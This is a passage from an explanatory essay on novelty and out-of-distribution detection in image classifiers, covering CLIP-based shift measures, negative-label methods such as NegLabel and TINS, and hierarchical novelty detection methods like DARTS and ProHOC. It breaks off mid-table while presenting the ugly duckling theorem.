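These features mix what a picture shows with how it looks. Long and colleagues separate the two with a matrix W that rotates the features f without changing their lengths or the angles between them. They then cut the result in half:

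f_sem = first half of f·W

f_cov = second half of f·W

The rotation W is learned from text alone. Each training step compares three phrases, for example "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a truck" and "a sketch of a dog". The photo of a dog should be closer to the sketch of a dog in the semantic half of the rotated features, and closer to the photo of a truck in the covariate half. The class names come from ImageNet-21K and the styles from stock phrases written for CLIP. Since CLIP aligns pictures with text, the same rotation can then split the features of pictures.

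The split was checked by classifying ImageNet-1K photographs with each half separately. Accuracy was 70.1% with the complete features, 67.5% with the semantic half, and 7.3% with the covariate half. The last figure is low but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes, so the covariate half still contains some class information.

The semantic shift of an image x is its distance to the nearest known image k:

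D_sem(x) = min over k of dist(x_sem, k_sem)

The covariate shift is calculated the same way on the other half. In practice they use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They applied this to 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images, with ImageNet-1K as the known set, and divided each kind of shift into eight levels. The 64 resulting groups vary greatly in size because the two shifts tend to go together. The group with the lowest level of both shifts has 472,201 images, while the group with the highest semantic shift and the lowest covariate shift has only 898.

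### What does a gain of 40 points mean?

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Most gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. The exceptions were GradNorm and RankFeat. RankFeat removes the strongest pattern from the network's features before scoring. The table shows how many points of AUROC some of the detectors gained per level of semantic shift, based on a straight line fitted through the eight levels. The last column comes from a second test set of ImageNet-21K classes drawn by an image generator in 51 styles.

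| Detector | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| GradNorm | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| RankFeat | 0.8 | 0.9 |

They suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. This may be true of RankFeat, but on the generated images GradNorm responded to semantic shift about as strongly as the others. GradNorm's results may depend on how many objects a picture contains. It tends to flag pictures for which the classifier spreads its probability evenly. Photographs often show several objects, while the generated images usually show one.

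Covariate shift had less effect on the photographs, at most 2.2 points per level, and larger shifts mostly made detection worse. Among the generated images, extreme styles such as papercut often improved detection, presumably because the detectors flagged the style itself. The Mahalanobis detector gained more per level of covariate shift on the generated images (2.9 points) than per level of semantic shift.

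The 40-point gain is also hard to interpret. Computing an AUROC requires a list of novel images, so every image in a group counts as novel, even in the groups closest to ImageNet-1K, where some images presumably show known classes. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on truly novel images and 50% on new pictures of known classes. If the lowest level held only known classes and the highest only novel ones, its AUROC would rise by 40 points from the lowest level to the highest, even though its ability to detect novelty had not changed. The real groups are surely less extreme, but how much of the gain comes from better detection still depends on which images are really novel, and the measurement was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

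### A separate "near" for every model

Galil and colleagues grade novel classes by how confidently the tested model mistakes them for known ones. For each novel class, they average the model's confidence over 150 photographs and keep 50 others for the test. They sort the classes by this average and form eleven overlapping groups of 1,000 classes each, from level 0, the easiest, to level 10, the hardest.

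"A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet" was designed to avoid a weakness of ImageNet-O, whose makers chose images that fooled one particular ResNet-50. All the other models in the study did better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50 did. A class that is hard for one model can be easy for another. For most of the novel classes, every difficulty level occurred with at least one of the 525 models. A few classes, such as the viceroy butterfly, reached the hardest level for most or all of the models.

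The drawback is that two models at level 10 are tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that we can still compare the models. Suppose model A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than model B has on B's. Model A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it outperforms B on those classes.

But this assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC. Suppose every photograph of a known class gets a confidence of 0.9. If every photograph of one novel class gets 0.7, the average is 0.7 and the AUROC is 100%. If half the photographs of a second novel class get 0.95 and the rest get 0.3, the average is only 0.625, but the AUROC is 50%. The second class is harder to detect but would get the lower grade. Even where the argument works, it shows only that A is better on B's hardest classes, and B could still be better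 on A's hardest classes.

Tailored levels are useful for finding a model's weak points, but someone who needs to detect fur seals wants to test every candidate model on fur seals. The levels also depend on the label set, because a model's confidence depends on the classes it was trained to tell apart.

Long and colleagues object that a model trained only on the known classes may be unreliable on other classes. They prefer CLIP as a neutral "referee" because they assume it has seen everything in the benchmark.

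### How neutral is the referee?

The distances are measured between photographs, so they don't depend on how the classes are grouped. Merging all of ImageNet-1K's dog breeds into one class, "dog", wouldn't change any of the distances, but it would turn an unseen breed from a novel class into a known one. The distances therefore can't determine whether the breed is novel.

The rotation still depends on a label set, because it learned what counts as class content from ImageNet-21K names. It therefore favours the kinds of difference that separate WordNet entries. If a museum sorted pictures into woodcuts, watercolours and photographs, much of the information it needed would be in the covariate half.

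CLIP's similarities also reflect how people caption pictures. In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) show a beach photograph from ImageNet that CLIP matches better with "costa rica" (31.5, with similarities multiplied by 100) than with "beach" (27.5), although the photograph doesn't show Costa Rica. They suggest that CLIP's training data strongly associated Costa Rica with beaches.

Galil and colleagues suspect a similar effect with butterflies, where CLIP may confuse two species that look different because both names contain the word "butterfly". The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average over the eleven levels, but it fell below the median at level 10.

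Finally, someone still has to choose a threshold. The eight levels put images in order, but a user who must decide whether to flag level 3 still faces the sorites problem of where to draw a line on a gradual scale.

### When the label set is a list of words

CLIP can also serve as the detector itself. This approach is called zero-shot because the user only types in the names of the known classes and doesn't train anything. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) is an early example. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler method, maximum concept matching (MCM). MCM computes the similarity s between the picture and a phrase for each label, such as "this is a photo of a dog". It divides each similarity by a temperature τ, which controls how much small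 differences count, then applies a softmax and takes the highest probability as the score. A high score means the picture is treated as familiar. MCM needs at least two labels, because with only one the score is always 1.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as out-of-distribution for CLIP if it belongs to none of the classes the user named, regardless of what CLIP learned in training.

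In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) gave six models each ImageNet-1K photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name deleted. Deleting the name made the photograph novel without changing the picture or the model. They set a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test. Depending on the model, only 46% to 58% of the answers that passed were correct, and the rest came from the test with the missing name. Adding more names to the list didn't help, because the models then made more mistakes.

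The experiment assumes that no other name on the list fits the picture. But ImageNet-1K has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so if one name is removed, a model can still give an answer that most people would call correct.

### How one word makes a husky novel

Since CLIP accepts any words, a detector can also use names for things outside the known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call these negative labels and their method NegLabel. If P is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the known labels and N is the same sum over the negative ones, the score is

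S(x) = P / (P + N)

With their temperature of 0.01, a label whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much.

Suppose the known labels are "dog" and "cat", and the only negative label is "teapot". A photograph of a husky has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat", 0.12 to "teapot" and 0.30 to "husky". A photograph of a beagle has the same similarities, except that its similarity to "husky" is 0.22. These numbers are invented, but they are in CLIP's usual range.

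| Known labels | Negative labels | Husky photograph | Beagle photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | teapot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog, cat | teapot, husky | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| dog, cat, husky | teapot | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, adding "husky" to the negative labels makes the husky novel and leaves the beagle familiar. That would suit a kennel that takes every dog except huskies, but it is a mistake for someone who wants to find dogs.

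Ansari and colleagues describe an ImageNet photograph of a daisy that scored 31.9 for the known label "daisy" but 34.2 for the negative label "african daisy", and an earlier detector flagged it as novel. They report that CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so a narrower negative label can easily outscore the known class that contains it.

To prevent this, NegLabel chooses negative labels far from the known ones. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from sources such as WordNet and keeps the 10,000 most distant. It defines a word's distance as the fifth percentile of its distances to all the known labels, so that a few unusual known labels don't have too much influence. With 1,000 known labels, about 50 can be closer to the word than that distance.

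This probably explains why "african daisy" can be very close to "daisy" and still count as far. ImageNet-1K has very few flowers, so few known labels are close to "african daisy". It has more than 100 dog classes, so the name of another breed would be close to far more than 50 known labels and would count as near. Whether a word becomes a negative label therefore depends on how many known labels are close to it.

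Ansari and colleagues remove such words by asking a large language model whether each negative label is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar known labels. They decided against WordNet, which lists "daisy" and "african daisy" side by side rather than one under the other. A botanist might agree with WordNet, since African daisies belong to different genera from the common daisy. With this filter and a new score for pictures that match several labels, the AUROC on NINCO rose from 77.9% to 81.9%.

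Newer methods get their negative labels in other ways. *NegAS* (2026), a method for object detection, has a language model propose them. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) creates them while the detector is running. When an image gets a low score, TINS adjusts the features of a made-up word until the phrase "a photo of" that word matches the image. A penalty keeps the word away from the known classes, in case the image is an unusual example of one. The new word then affects the scores of later images, so the same image could pass at first and be flagged later.

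With ImageNet-1K as the known set, TINS achieved an average AUROC of 98.5% on four common test sets, compared with 94.2% for NegLabel. On SSB-hard and NINCO, whose novel classes are closer to the known ones, TINS averaged 82.7%, compared with 75.2% for NegLabel, but it still accepted 57.9% of novel images as known at the usual threshold.

TINS reached 97.1% on Places, one of the four common sets. That is suspiciously high, because the audit found known objects in more than half of its Places images. The same calculation as for SSB-hard gives only about 70% for a detector that treats those images as known, so TINS must be flagging many images of known objects too. It learns from the images it is tested on, so it may have learned what Places images look like.

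### Dalmatians and Great Pyrenees

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test called ImageNet-X. It groups ImageNet-1K's classes by their direct parent in WordNet and splits each group between known and novel, with 500 classes on each side. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is novel. All the images come from the same collection, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections.

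The table compares AUROCs on ImageNet-X with those on the usual, more distant test sets. EOE uses a language model to generate classes that might appear, and NegPrompt learns its negative prompts from 16 images of each known class.

| Method | Usual test sets | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 77.1% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% |

NegLabel is the best of the four on the usual sets but the worst on ImageNet-X, where it does worse than MCM, which uses no negative labels. This is consistent with NegLabel's choice of negative labels that are far from the known ones, since labels far from every dog are little help in telling a Great Pyrenees from a dalmatian.

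ImageNet-X is also a little easier than its description suggests. Its 1,000 classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 parents have only one class each, and those classes have no sibling on the other side of the split between known and novel. Noda and colleagues also tested satellite photographs, with 31 types of building or land use known and 31 novel. None of the nine methods they compared scored above 57% on those photographs.

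### Can a class be novel to a model that has already seen it?

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and at least one of them very likely showed a Great Pyrenees. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know exactly what the training data contained. *Continual Learning with Foundation Models* (2022) therefore leaves CLIP out of its comparison of familiar and unfamiliar classes. It notes that CLIP is exceptionally good at recognising car models, which suggests that its training data included them.

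Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, conclude that defining novelty by category no longer makes sense for such models, since their training data has no closed list of classes. They define it instead by whether the model learned enough in training about the object as it appears in the picture. An object counts as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, mostly about common things. They selected objects that image-text models matched poorly with their names, then had people check the selection. The ten models they tested did markedly worse on these cases, which is partly to be expected given how the cases were selected.

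Under this definition, a dog half hidden behind a sofa can be OOD for a model that has seen millions of dogs. Knowing this helps someone decide when to trust the model's answer. But if the user's list includes "dog", the hidden dog belongs to a known class, and a detector for new classes shouldn't flag it. The missing list of training classes is a problem only if "novel" has to mean "absent from training", since the user's own list is short and easy to check.

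Prior exposure affects what the tests can show. A negative label such as "husky" works only because CLIP has already learned what huskies look like, so ImageNet-X tests whether a detector can flag a familiar breed that is missing from a list. Its results are weak evidence of how a detector would handle the 59 moth species from Barro Colorado Island that are probably new to science, because those species don't yet have names that could appear in a caption.

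## Can a detector answer "an unknown kind of dog" instead of yes or no?

Hierarchical novelty detection aims to place a novel input in the narrowest known class that contains it, much as a person would call an unfamiliar breed some kind of dog. An unseen husky should be labeled "dog, unknown breed" and a horse "animal, unknown kind". A yes-or-no detector gives the same answer for an unseen dog breed and a fire engine if neither is on its list.

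Most of the examples below use one small tree. "Animal" contains "cat" and "dog", "cat" contains "lynx" and "leopard", and "dog" contains "beagle" and "poodle". The unseen class is the caracal, a wild cat with tufted ears that looks much like a lynx.

### Trading detail for accuracy

The idea of answering with a broader class began as a way to avoid mistakes on known classes. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, count an answer as correct if it names the true class or any class above it. A classifier could then be right every time by answering "entity", so they also reward detail. The reward for a correct answer v is the information it gives:

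r(v) = log₂(number of known classes) − log₂(number of known classes under v)

In the small tree, a correct answer of "lynx" scores 2 bits, "cat" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0. Any wrong answer scores 0. The aim is to get the highest average score while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, such as 90%.

Their algorithm, DARTS, adds the same constant λ to every reward and picks the class with the highest value of

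(r(v) + λ) · p(v|x)

where p(v|x) is the total probability of the known classes under v. A larger λ makes detail count for less, which favours broad answers. DARTS searches for the λ that just reaches the required accuracy on a set of validation images.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for lynx, 0.4 for leopard and 0.1 for the two dogs together. DARTS labels it "lynx" if λ is below 0.25, "cat" if λ is between 0.25 and 9, and "animal" if λ is above 9. Deng and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier that was correct 41.5% of the time on a thousand ImageNet classes. With the accuracy set to 90%, DARTS gave a specific class for 28% of the images, a broader one for 55%, and only "entity" for the remaining 17%.

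They also removed three dog breeds and two vehicles from the training set. Every answer an ordinary classifier can give for these is wrong, but DARTS often gave a correct broader class.

It did so only because the classifier was uncertain. If a caracal looks so much like a lynx that "lynx" gets a probability of 0.95, "leopard" 0.02 and the dogs 0.03, DARTS returns "lynx" until λ reaches 38 and then "animal", so no value of λ gives "cat". Li and colleagues found the same weakness in yes-or-no detectors.

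### A place in the tree for "unknown cat"

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, made "unknown cat" one of the answers a detector can give. They started from the known classes and added all the broader classes above them. If a broader class had only one known class under it, they merged the two, because both would have the same training images. On ImageNet, merging reduced the number of broader classes from 860 to 396.

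Every remaining parent then gets one extra child, a virtual novel class for everything that belongs to the parent but to none of its known children. The small tree gets three virtual novel classes, "unknown cat", "unknown dog" and "unknown animal".

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to use the tree. The top-down method has a separate classifier at each parent. It starts at "animal", chooses between "cat" and "dog", then moves to the chosen class and chooses again. It stops when the probabilities of the n children are too close to even, as measured by

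D = Σ (1/n) · log( (1/n) / pᵢ )

D is zero if all the children are equally likely. With two children and natural logarithms, it rises to 0.51 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Each parent has its own threshold for D. The classifier for cats is also trained on dogs, and the training pushes its probabilities for them towards even, so that it learns to give lynx and leopard similar probabilities when an animal is neither.

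The drawback is that mistakes add up. If each choice is correct 95% of the time, a sequence of seven choices is entirely correct only about 70% of the time.

The flattened method instead makes a single choice, using one softmax over the known classes and the virtual novel classes. This gives seven possible answers in the small tree and 1,396 on ImageNet. There are no training images for "unknown cat", so Lee and colleagues had to make some from images of the known classes.

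Their simpler approach relabels a random share of the photographs, so some photographs of lynxes are labelled "unknown cat". This penalises the network for correctly answering "lynx" on those photographs. Their better approach, leave-one-out training, temporarily removes part of the tree and works out what the correct answer would be without it. A photograph of a lynx gives three training comparisons.

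| Class removed | Correct answer | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | lynx | leopard, beagle, poodle |
| lynx | unknown cat | leopard, beagle, poodle |
| cat | unknown animal | beagle, poodle |

"Lynx" never competes with "unknown cat" on this photograph, so the network can learn to give both of them high scores.

A combined version of the two methods uses the outputs of the top-down classifiers, instead of image features, as the input for leave-one-out training.

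### Exactly the right parent

A system can always recognise more novel classes by answering "unknown" more often, but it then mislabels more images of known classes. To compare methods fairly, Lee and colleagues add a constant to the scores of all the virtual novel classes and adjust it until the system labels exactly 50% of the known images correctly. They then report novel accuracy, the share of novel images that the system assigns to the right parent.

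| Method | ImageNet | 50 kinds of animal | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, adapted | 10.9% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| Relabelling | 15.3% | 45.7% | 38.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 15.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Leave-one-out with top-down outputs | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.3% |

The ImageNet test is hard because it has about 16,000 novel classes and an answer one step too high in the tree counts as wrong. In one example, the adapted DARTS labels an American foxhound "beagle", while the model trained with leave-one-out gives the correct parent class. Still, a system that gets half the known images wrong to place a fifth of the novel ones correctly would be hard to use.

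Pyakurel and Yu (2024), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation*, attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of competition between "lynx" and "unknown cat". In their tests on birds, leave-one-out training gave similar scores to known and novel species.

They train the network to output an amount of evidence r for each answer. The probability of an answer k is

p_k = (r_k + 1) / Σⱼ (rⱼ + 1)

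For a photograph of a lynx, the training aims at a high value of r + 1 for "lynx", such as 45, and a moderate value for "unknown cat" and "unknown animal", such as 10. The wrong answers should get 1, so "lynx" clearly scores highest. For a caracal, the network should assign little evidence to "lynx", so a moderate amount for "unknown cat" is enough for that answer to score highest.

With top-down outputs as input, this raised novel accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9% on birds, from 42.4% to 47.7% on a collection of traffic signs, and from 50.3% to 52.5% on the 50 kinds of animal. However, the starting figures come from Pyakurel and Yu's rerun of leave-one-out training, and Lee and colleagues had reported 53.6% on the animals.

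In another experiment, they raised the prior probability of the "unknown" answers until the system no longer got any known species right. Even then, novel accuracy never went above 57% on birds or 22% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a deep tree. So besides failing to notice that some birds are new, the system puts many new birds under the wrong parent.

### One network for each level

*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) does not train for the virtual novel classes. It trains an ordinary classifier for each level of the tree and calculates the probability of "unknown" from the outputs. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs should learn features that all cats share, such as ear shape, while one that tells lynxes from leopards may rely on details such as the coat, which might look different in a new species. A caracal should therefore get a confident "cat" from the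 first network and an uncertain answer from the second.

The probability of each final answer is a product of the steps that lead to it:

p(unknown cat) = p(cat) × p(unknown | cat)

p(lynx) = p(cat) × p(lynx | cat)

The first factor comes directly from the network for cats and dogs. No network learns the second, so Wallin and colleagues build it from two signs of doubt in the network for species. Let P be the total probability that this network gives to lynx and leopard together. The rest, 1 − P, has gone to species that aren't cats, which is odd if the animal is one. The other sign is the entropy H of the split between lynx and leopard, which is zero if one of them has all of P and highest if they share it equally. The sum of the two is the score for "unknown":

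s = H + (1 − P)

Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities:

p(unknown | cat) = s / (s + P)

p(lynx | cat) = p_lynx / (s + P)

Suppose the first network gives a photograph of a caracal 0.96 for "cat" and 0.04 for "dog". The second gives it 0.45 for lynx, 0.30 for leopard, 0.15 for beagle and 0.10 for poodle. Then P is 0.75. Lynx has 60% of this and leopard 40%, so H is 0.67 with natural logarithms, and s is 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92. The probability of "unknown" given "cat" is 0.92 / 1.67, or 0.55, and that of "unknown cat" is 0.96 × 0.55, or 0.53.

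The table compares this with a simpler version of the method that uses only 1 − P, and with a real lynx. For the lynx, the first network assigns 0.99 to "cat", and the second assigns 0.96 to lynx, 0.02 to leopard and 0.01 to each dog.

| Answer | Caracal, 1 − P only | Caracal, both signs | Lynx, both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| lynx | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| leopard | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| unknown cat | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
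| a dog of any kind | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

ProHOC chooses the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps along the tree, even if another answer is more probable. In the first column of the table, "lynx" is the most probable answer, but its expected distance is 0.95. "Unknown cat" counts as the class "cat", which is one step from both lynx and leopard, so its expected distance is lower, at 0.81, and ProHOC chooses it. Like DARTS, ProHOC tends to choose a broader answer when the probability is split among specific ones.

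The score for "unknown" depends on how many known children a parent has, because entropy can be higher when there are more of them. If the second network splits its probability evenly between two cats and assigns none to the dogs, "unknown" gets a probability of 0.41 given "cat". With an even split among 20 cats, it gets 0.75. Adding known species to a branch therefore changes how readily the system can answer "unknown" there.

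### How well does it work?

Wallin and colleagues first tested whether networks trained to predict broader classes are better at placing images of unseen classes. On aircraft, those networks put 67.3% of the novel images in the correct broader class, compared with 50.3% when the probabilities from the most detailed network were added up. The difference was much smaller on species (76.5% against 73.6%) and on ImageNet classes (70.1% against 68.5%). Lang and colleagues had found that finer labels made networks better at sorting known birds into broad groups, so the advantage of broad labels seems to be specific to unseen classes.

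The next table gives the main results on iNaturalist19, a collection of species photographs, with 721 known classes and 289 novel ones. All classes count equally in the accuracies. The average distance is the mean number of steps in the class hierarchy between the answer and the truth, with known and novel classes each counting for half.

| Method | Known accuracy | Novel accuracy | Average distance |
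|---|---|---|---|
| Always name a known species | 72.4% | 0% | 1.54 |
| Earlier top-down method | 68.1% | 8.4% | 1.28 |
| ProHOC, 1 − P only | 66.1% | 18.0% | 1.06 |
| ProHOC, both signs | 57.7% | 35.6% | 0.94 |
| Correct level supplied | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.83 |

ProHOC has the best average distance of the realistic methods, even though the researchers tuned the earlier method's thresholds on the test images. It is nearly 15 points less accurate on known species than a classifier that always names a species. But the average distance for known species alone also improved, from 0.85 to 0.78, so many of the changed answers must have replaced a wrong species with a broader class nearer the truth.

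The last row shows how the same networks would perform if they were given the correct level. Novel accuracy would more than double, so choosing the level is evidently harder for them than recognising the broader class.

ProHOC can also label an input as outside the tree. With this option, an aircraft classifier rejected 78.2% of photographs of office objects, but its average accuracy on aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

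Distance in the tree is more forgiving than exact accuracy, but it can score a vague answer and a false one the same. If the correct answer for a caracal is "cat", then "animal" and "lynx" are both one step away, even though "animal" is true and "lynx" is false. Deng and colleagues would count only "animal" as correct. For someone counting lynxes in a nature reserve, "lynx" would surely be the worse mistake, so an average distance can hide the errors that matter most.

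### Learning from unlabelled and half-labelled photographs

ProHOC trains only on known classes. In practice, unlabelled photographs of both known and novel classes are often plentiful, and *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) uses them to improve ProHOC.

The usual technique uses a network's confident predictions on unlabelled images as new training labels. This works badly for novel classes, because a high probability for "unknown cat" did not indicate that the answer was right. The method therefore uses a weaker label, "somewhere under cat", and adds up the probabilities of all the answers in that branch. In the example above, "unknown cat" has a probability of only 0.53, but the whole cat branch has 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.95. The photograph can therefore help train the network for cats and dogs without affecting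 the one for species.

As training went on, the network tended to place novel photographs too far down the tree. Correct labels mostly appeared early and wrong ones later, so the method stops assigning new labels at each node after the initial surge.

With only 20 labelled photographs per species on iNaturalist19, this gave an average distance of 0.69. Training on all the labels but no unlabelled photographs gave 0.71. Both beat the earlier paper's 0.94, but they use features from DINOv2, the large network trained without labels, and a slightly different test set, so the unlabelled photographs don't explain that gap. The unlabelled photographs also came from the same novel classes as the test, which makes the task easier than if the detector had no earlier examples of those classes.

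In *Arbor*, published in November, Mohammad and Younis (2026) study a related case that arises when people merge datasets. Suppose one dataset labels container ships "container ship", and another labels all its ships "cargo ship". Bulk carriers occur only in the second, so no image has the label "bulk carrier". For the images labeled "cargo ship", standard training allows any split of probability among the types of cargo ship. Because only the known types have labels of their own, they receive all the probability, and the network classifies a bulk carrier as a container ship.

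Arbor adds a virtual novel class under "cargo ship" and uses the frequency of broad labels to train it. Suppose 90% of the images of known types have only the broad label. If c is the probability that an image like this one has the broad label, the best estimate that its type is novel is

(c − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9)

or zero if that is negative. At c = 0.9 the image looks like any known type, at 0.95 the estimate is 50%, and at 1 it is 100%. The labels alone can't supply the figure of 90%, as Mohammad and Younis prove. They estimate it by assuming that all types under the same parent have equally many images.

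The table gives the share of novel images that each method assigned to the correct parent, with 90% of the known labels made broad.

| Method | Cars | Birds | Aircraft | iNaturalist19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven hierarchical classifiers | 14% | 17% | 17% | 35% |
| Method of Lee and colleagues, adapted | 68% | 45% | 57% | 43% |
| Best correction applied after training | 77% | 72% | 78% | – |
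| Arbor | 85% | 76% | 83% | 68% |

These are the best current results for this version of the problem, although one of the ordinary hierarchical classifiers did as well as Arbor on CIFAR-100 (81% against 80%). The results aren't comparable with ProHOC's 35.6%, because Arbor trains on photographs of the novel classes under their broad labels. Arbor also needs a tree that already lists the bulk carrier. Mohammad and Younis call a class missing from the tree "unseen", not "novel".

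Other recent work uses the tree in different ways. In *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection*, Pyakurel and Yu (2025) argue that separate detectors at each node can perform poorly, so they build a representation from the whole tree. *NEST* (2026) uses the tree for object detection and gives every unknown object in a picture a broader category. It models each category by its known members, with extra spread to leave room for unseen ones.

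*TaxoSAE* (2026) applies a tree to the internal activity of a language model, using sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into separate features. The researchers trained features for 18 animals and then asked the model about 24 others. At the most detailed level, which had no "none" option, the features usually pointed to a close relative, such as "cow" for a pig or "salmon" for a tuna. The level above gave the correct group, such as "mammal", for 63.9% of questions.

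### What happens to the forced choice?

A yes-or-no detector needs a rule for whether a new breed counts as novel. A hierarchical detector can answer "dog, unknown breed", which is useful both to people who want to identify dogs and to people who want to identify breeds. Wallin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a penny-farthing. Labelling it a "slow-moving vehicle" is much more informative than "unknown" and safer than mistaking it for a moped.

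The designer still decides which answer is correct, but now does so by drawing the tree. Suppose we add the domestic cat to the known classes and the biologists' subfamily of small cats to the tree. This subfamily contains the domestic cat, the lynx and the caracal, but not the leopard. The correct answer for the caracal changes from "unknown cat" to "unknown small cat", and a system that still answers "unknown cat" is now one step off.

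The question of what counts as a novel class also remains at the bottom of the tree. People sometimes call the caracal the "desert lynx". If the designer's class "lynx" follows common names, then "lynx" is the right answer for a caracal, and the caracal is not a novel class.

Wallin and colleagues edited the class tree that defines the correct answers in their ImageNet test. The original tree, derived from WordNet, put laptops nine steps from computer keyboards, so they rearranged parts of it by visual similarity. They had good reason to, since their method can't place a new class that doesn't look like its siblings. But the test therefore measures agreement with a tree they had already edited to reflect appearance.

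### Six trees for human activities

Choosing a tree is harder for data from body-worn sensors, because there is no standard classification of human activities. For *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 19 activities, such as walking, cycling and riding a tram, with sensors on the lower back and forearm. They point out that experts might not agree on whether running is closer to walking or to kicking.

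Activities that people describe differently can also produce almost the same motion-sensor readings, as standing still and riding in a lift do. McCarthy and colleagues therefore build the tree from the data. They average a network's features for each activity, merge the two closest activities into a group, and keep merging the closest pair until everything is in one group.

They compared this tree with five others by holding out tram rides, cycling and sitting in turn as the novel activity. They also tested the same network without a tree.

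| Source of the tree | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| WordNet | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT 4.5, from the activity names | 62.4% |
| No tree | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5, from the activity names | 70.8% |
| Simple statistics of the sensor data | 73.5% |
| Distribution of the sensor values | 74.3% |
| Network features | 77.4% |

The two worst trees did worse than having no tree. The results had standard deviations of 7 to 13 points, and the three trees built from sensor data didn't differ significantly from one another. Gemini's tree wasn't significantly worse than the best one either. The choice of tree hardly affected how well the system recognised known activities.

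The results depended even more on which activity was left out of training. With the tree from network features, the AUROC was 89.8% for dragging a heavy bag but 29.5% for running, far below chance. The system usually scored running as more familiar than the activities it had trained on. But its answers for running were very close to the correct place in the tree, so it was mistaking running for something similar. This is a failure only if the user needs to know that someone is running, rather than just moving fast on foot.

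A tree built from the data groups activities that produce similar sensor readings, and these groups needn't correspond to anything with a name. A user can still understand the answer "something like standing or riding in a lift", but may not be able to make sense of a group of eight assorted activities. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that someone who cares about what the groups mean might prefer Gemini's tree, despite its lower score.

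### Inputs that fit two branches

ProHOC assumes that every input belongs to exactly one place in the tree, but many things don't. Dogs, for example, have two parents in WordNet. Lee and colleagues note that this can cause errors in the top-down method. "Carnivore" and "domestic animal" are both right for a familiar dog, so a classifier that has to choose between them may divide its probability evenly. The method treats an even division as a sign of novelty, so it stops there and reports an unknown animal.

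A photograph can cause the same problem even if the class tree is well organized. If it shows a lynx and a beagle, the network that separates cats from dogs may give each a probability of 0.5. A system that can stop at the top of the tree could then answer "unknown animal", although both are known classes.

An amphibious car is harder to classify because it is a single object that is both a car and a boat. "Unknown vehicle" is true but leaves out that it is both. The flattened method doesn't have to choose a path, since it compares all the answers at once. But if a test accepts only one answer, somebody still has to decide whether that answer is unknown car, unknown boat or unknown vehicle.

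## Is there a correct way to divide things into classes?

McCarthy and colleagues had six trees of human activities to choose from because there is no standard one. According to one well-known argument, no division into classes can be the correct one, because everything is equally similar to everything else unless we decide beforehand which properties matter. If that is right, designers can't rely on a correct division to give "novel" the same meaning for everyone.

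### Why a beagle is as similar to a truck as to a poodle

Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson sets out the proof using predicates, which are descriptions that are true of some things and false of others.

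Suppose the world contains only a beagle, a poodle and a truck. Each predicate is either true or false of each of them. If we count predicates as the same when they are true of the same things, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates.

| Predicate | Beagle | Poodle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a beagle | yes | no | no |
| is a poodle | no | yes | no |
| is a truck | no | no | yes |
| is a dog | yes | yes | no |
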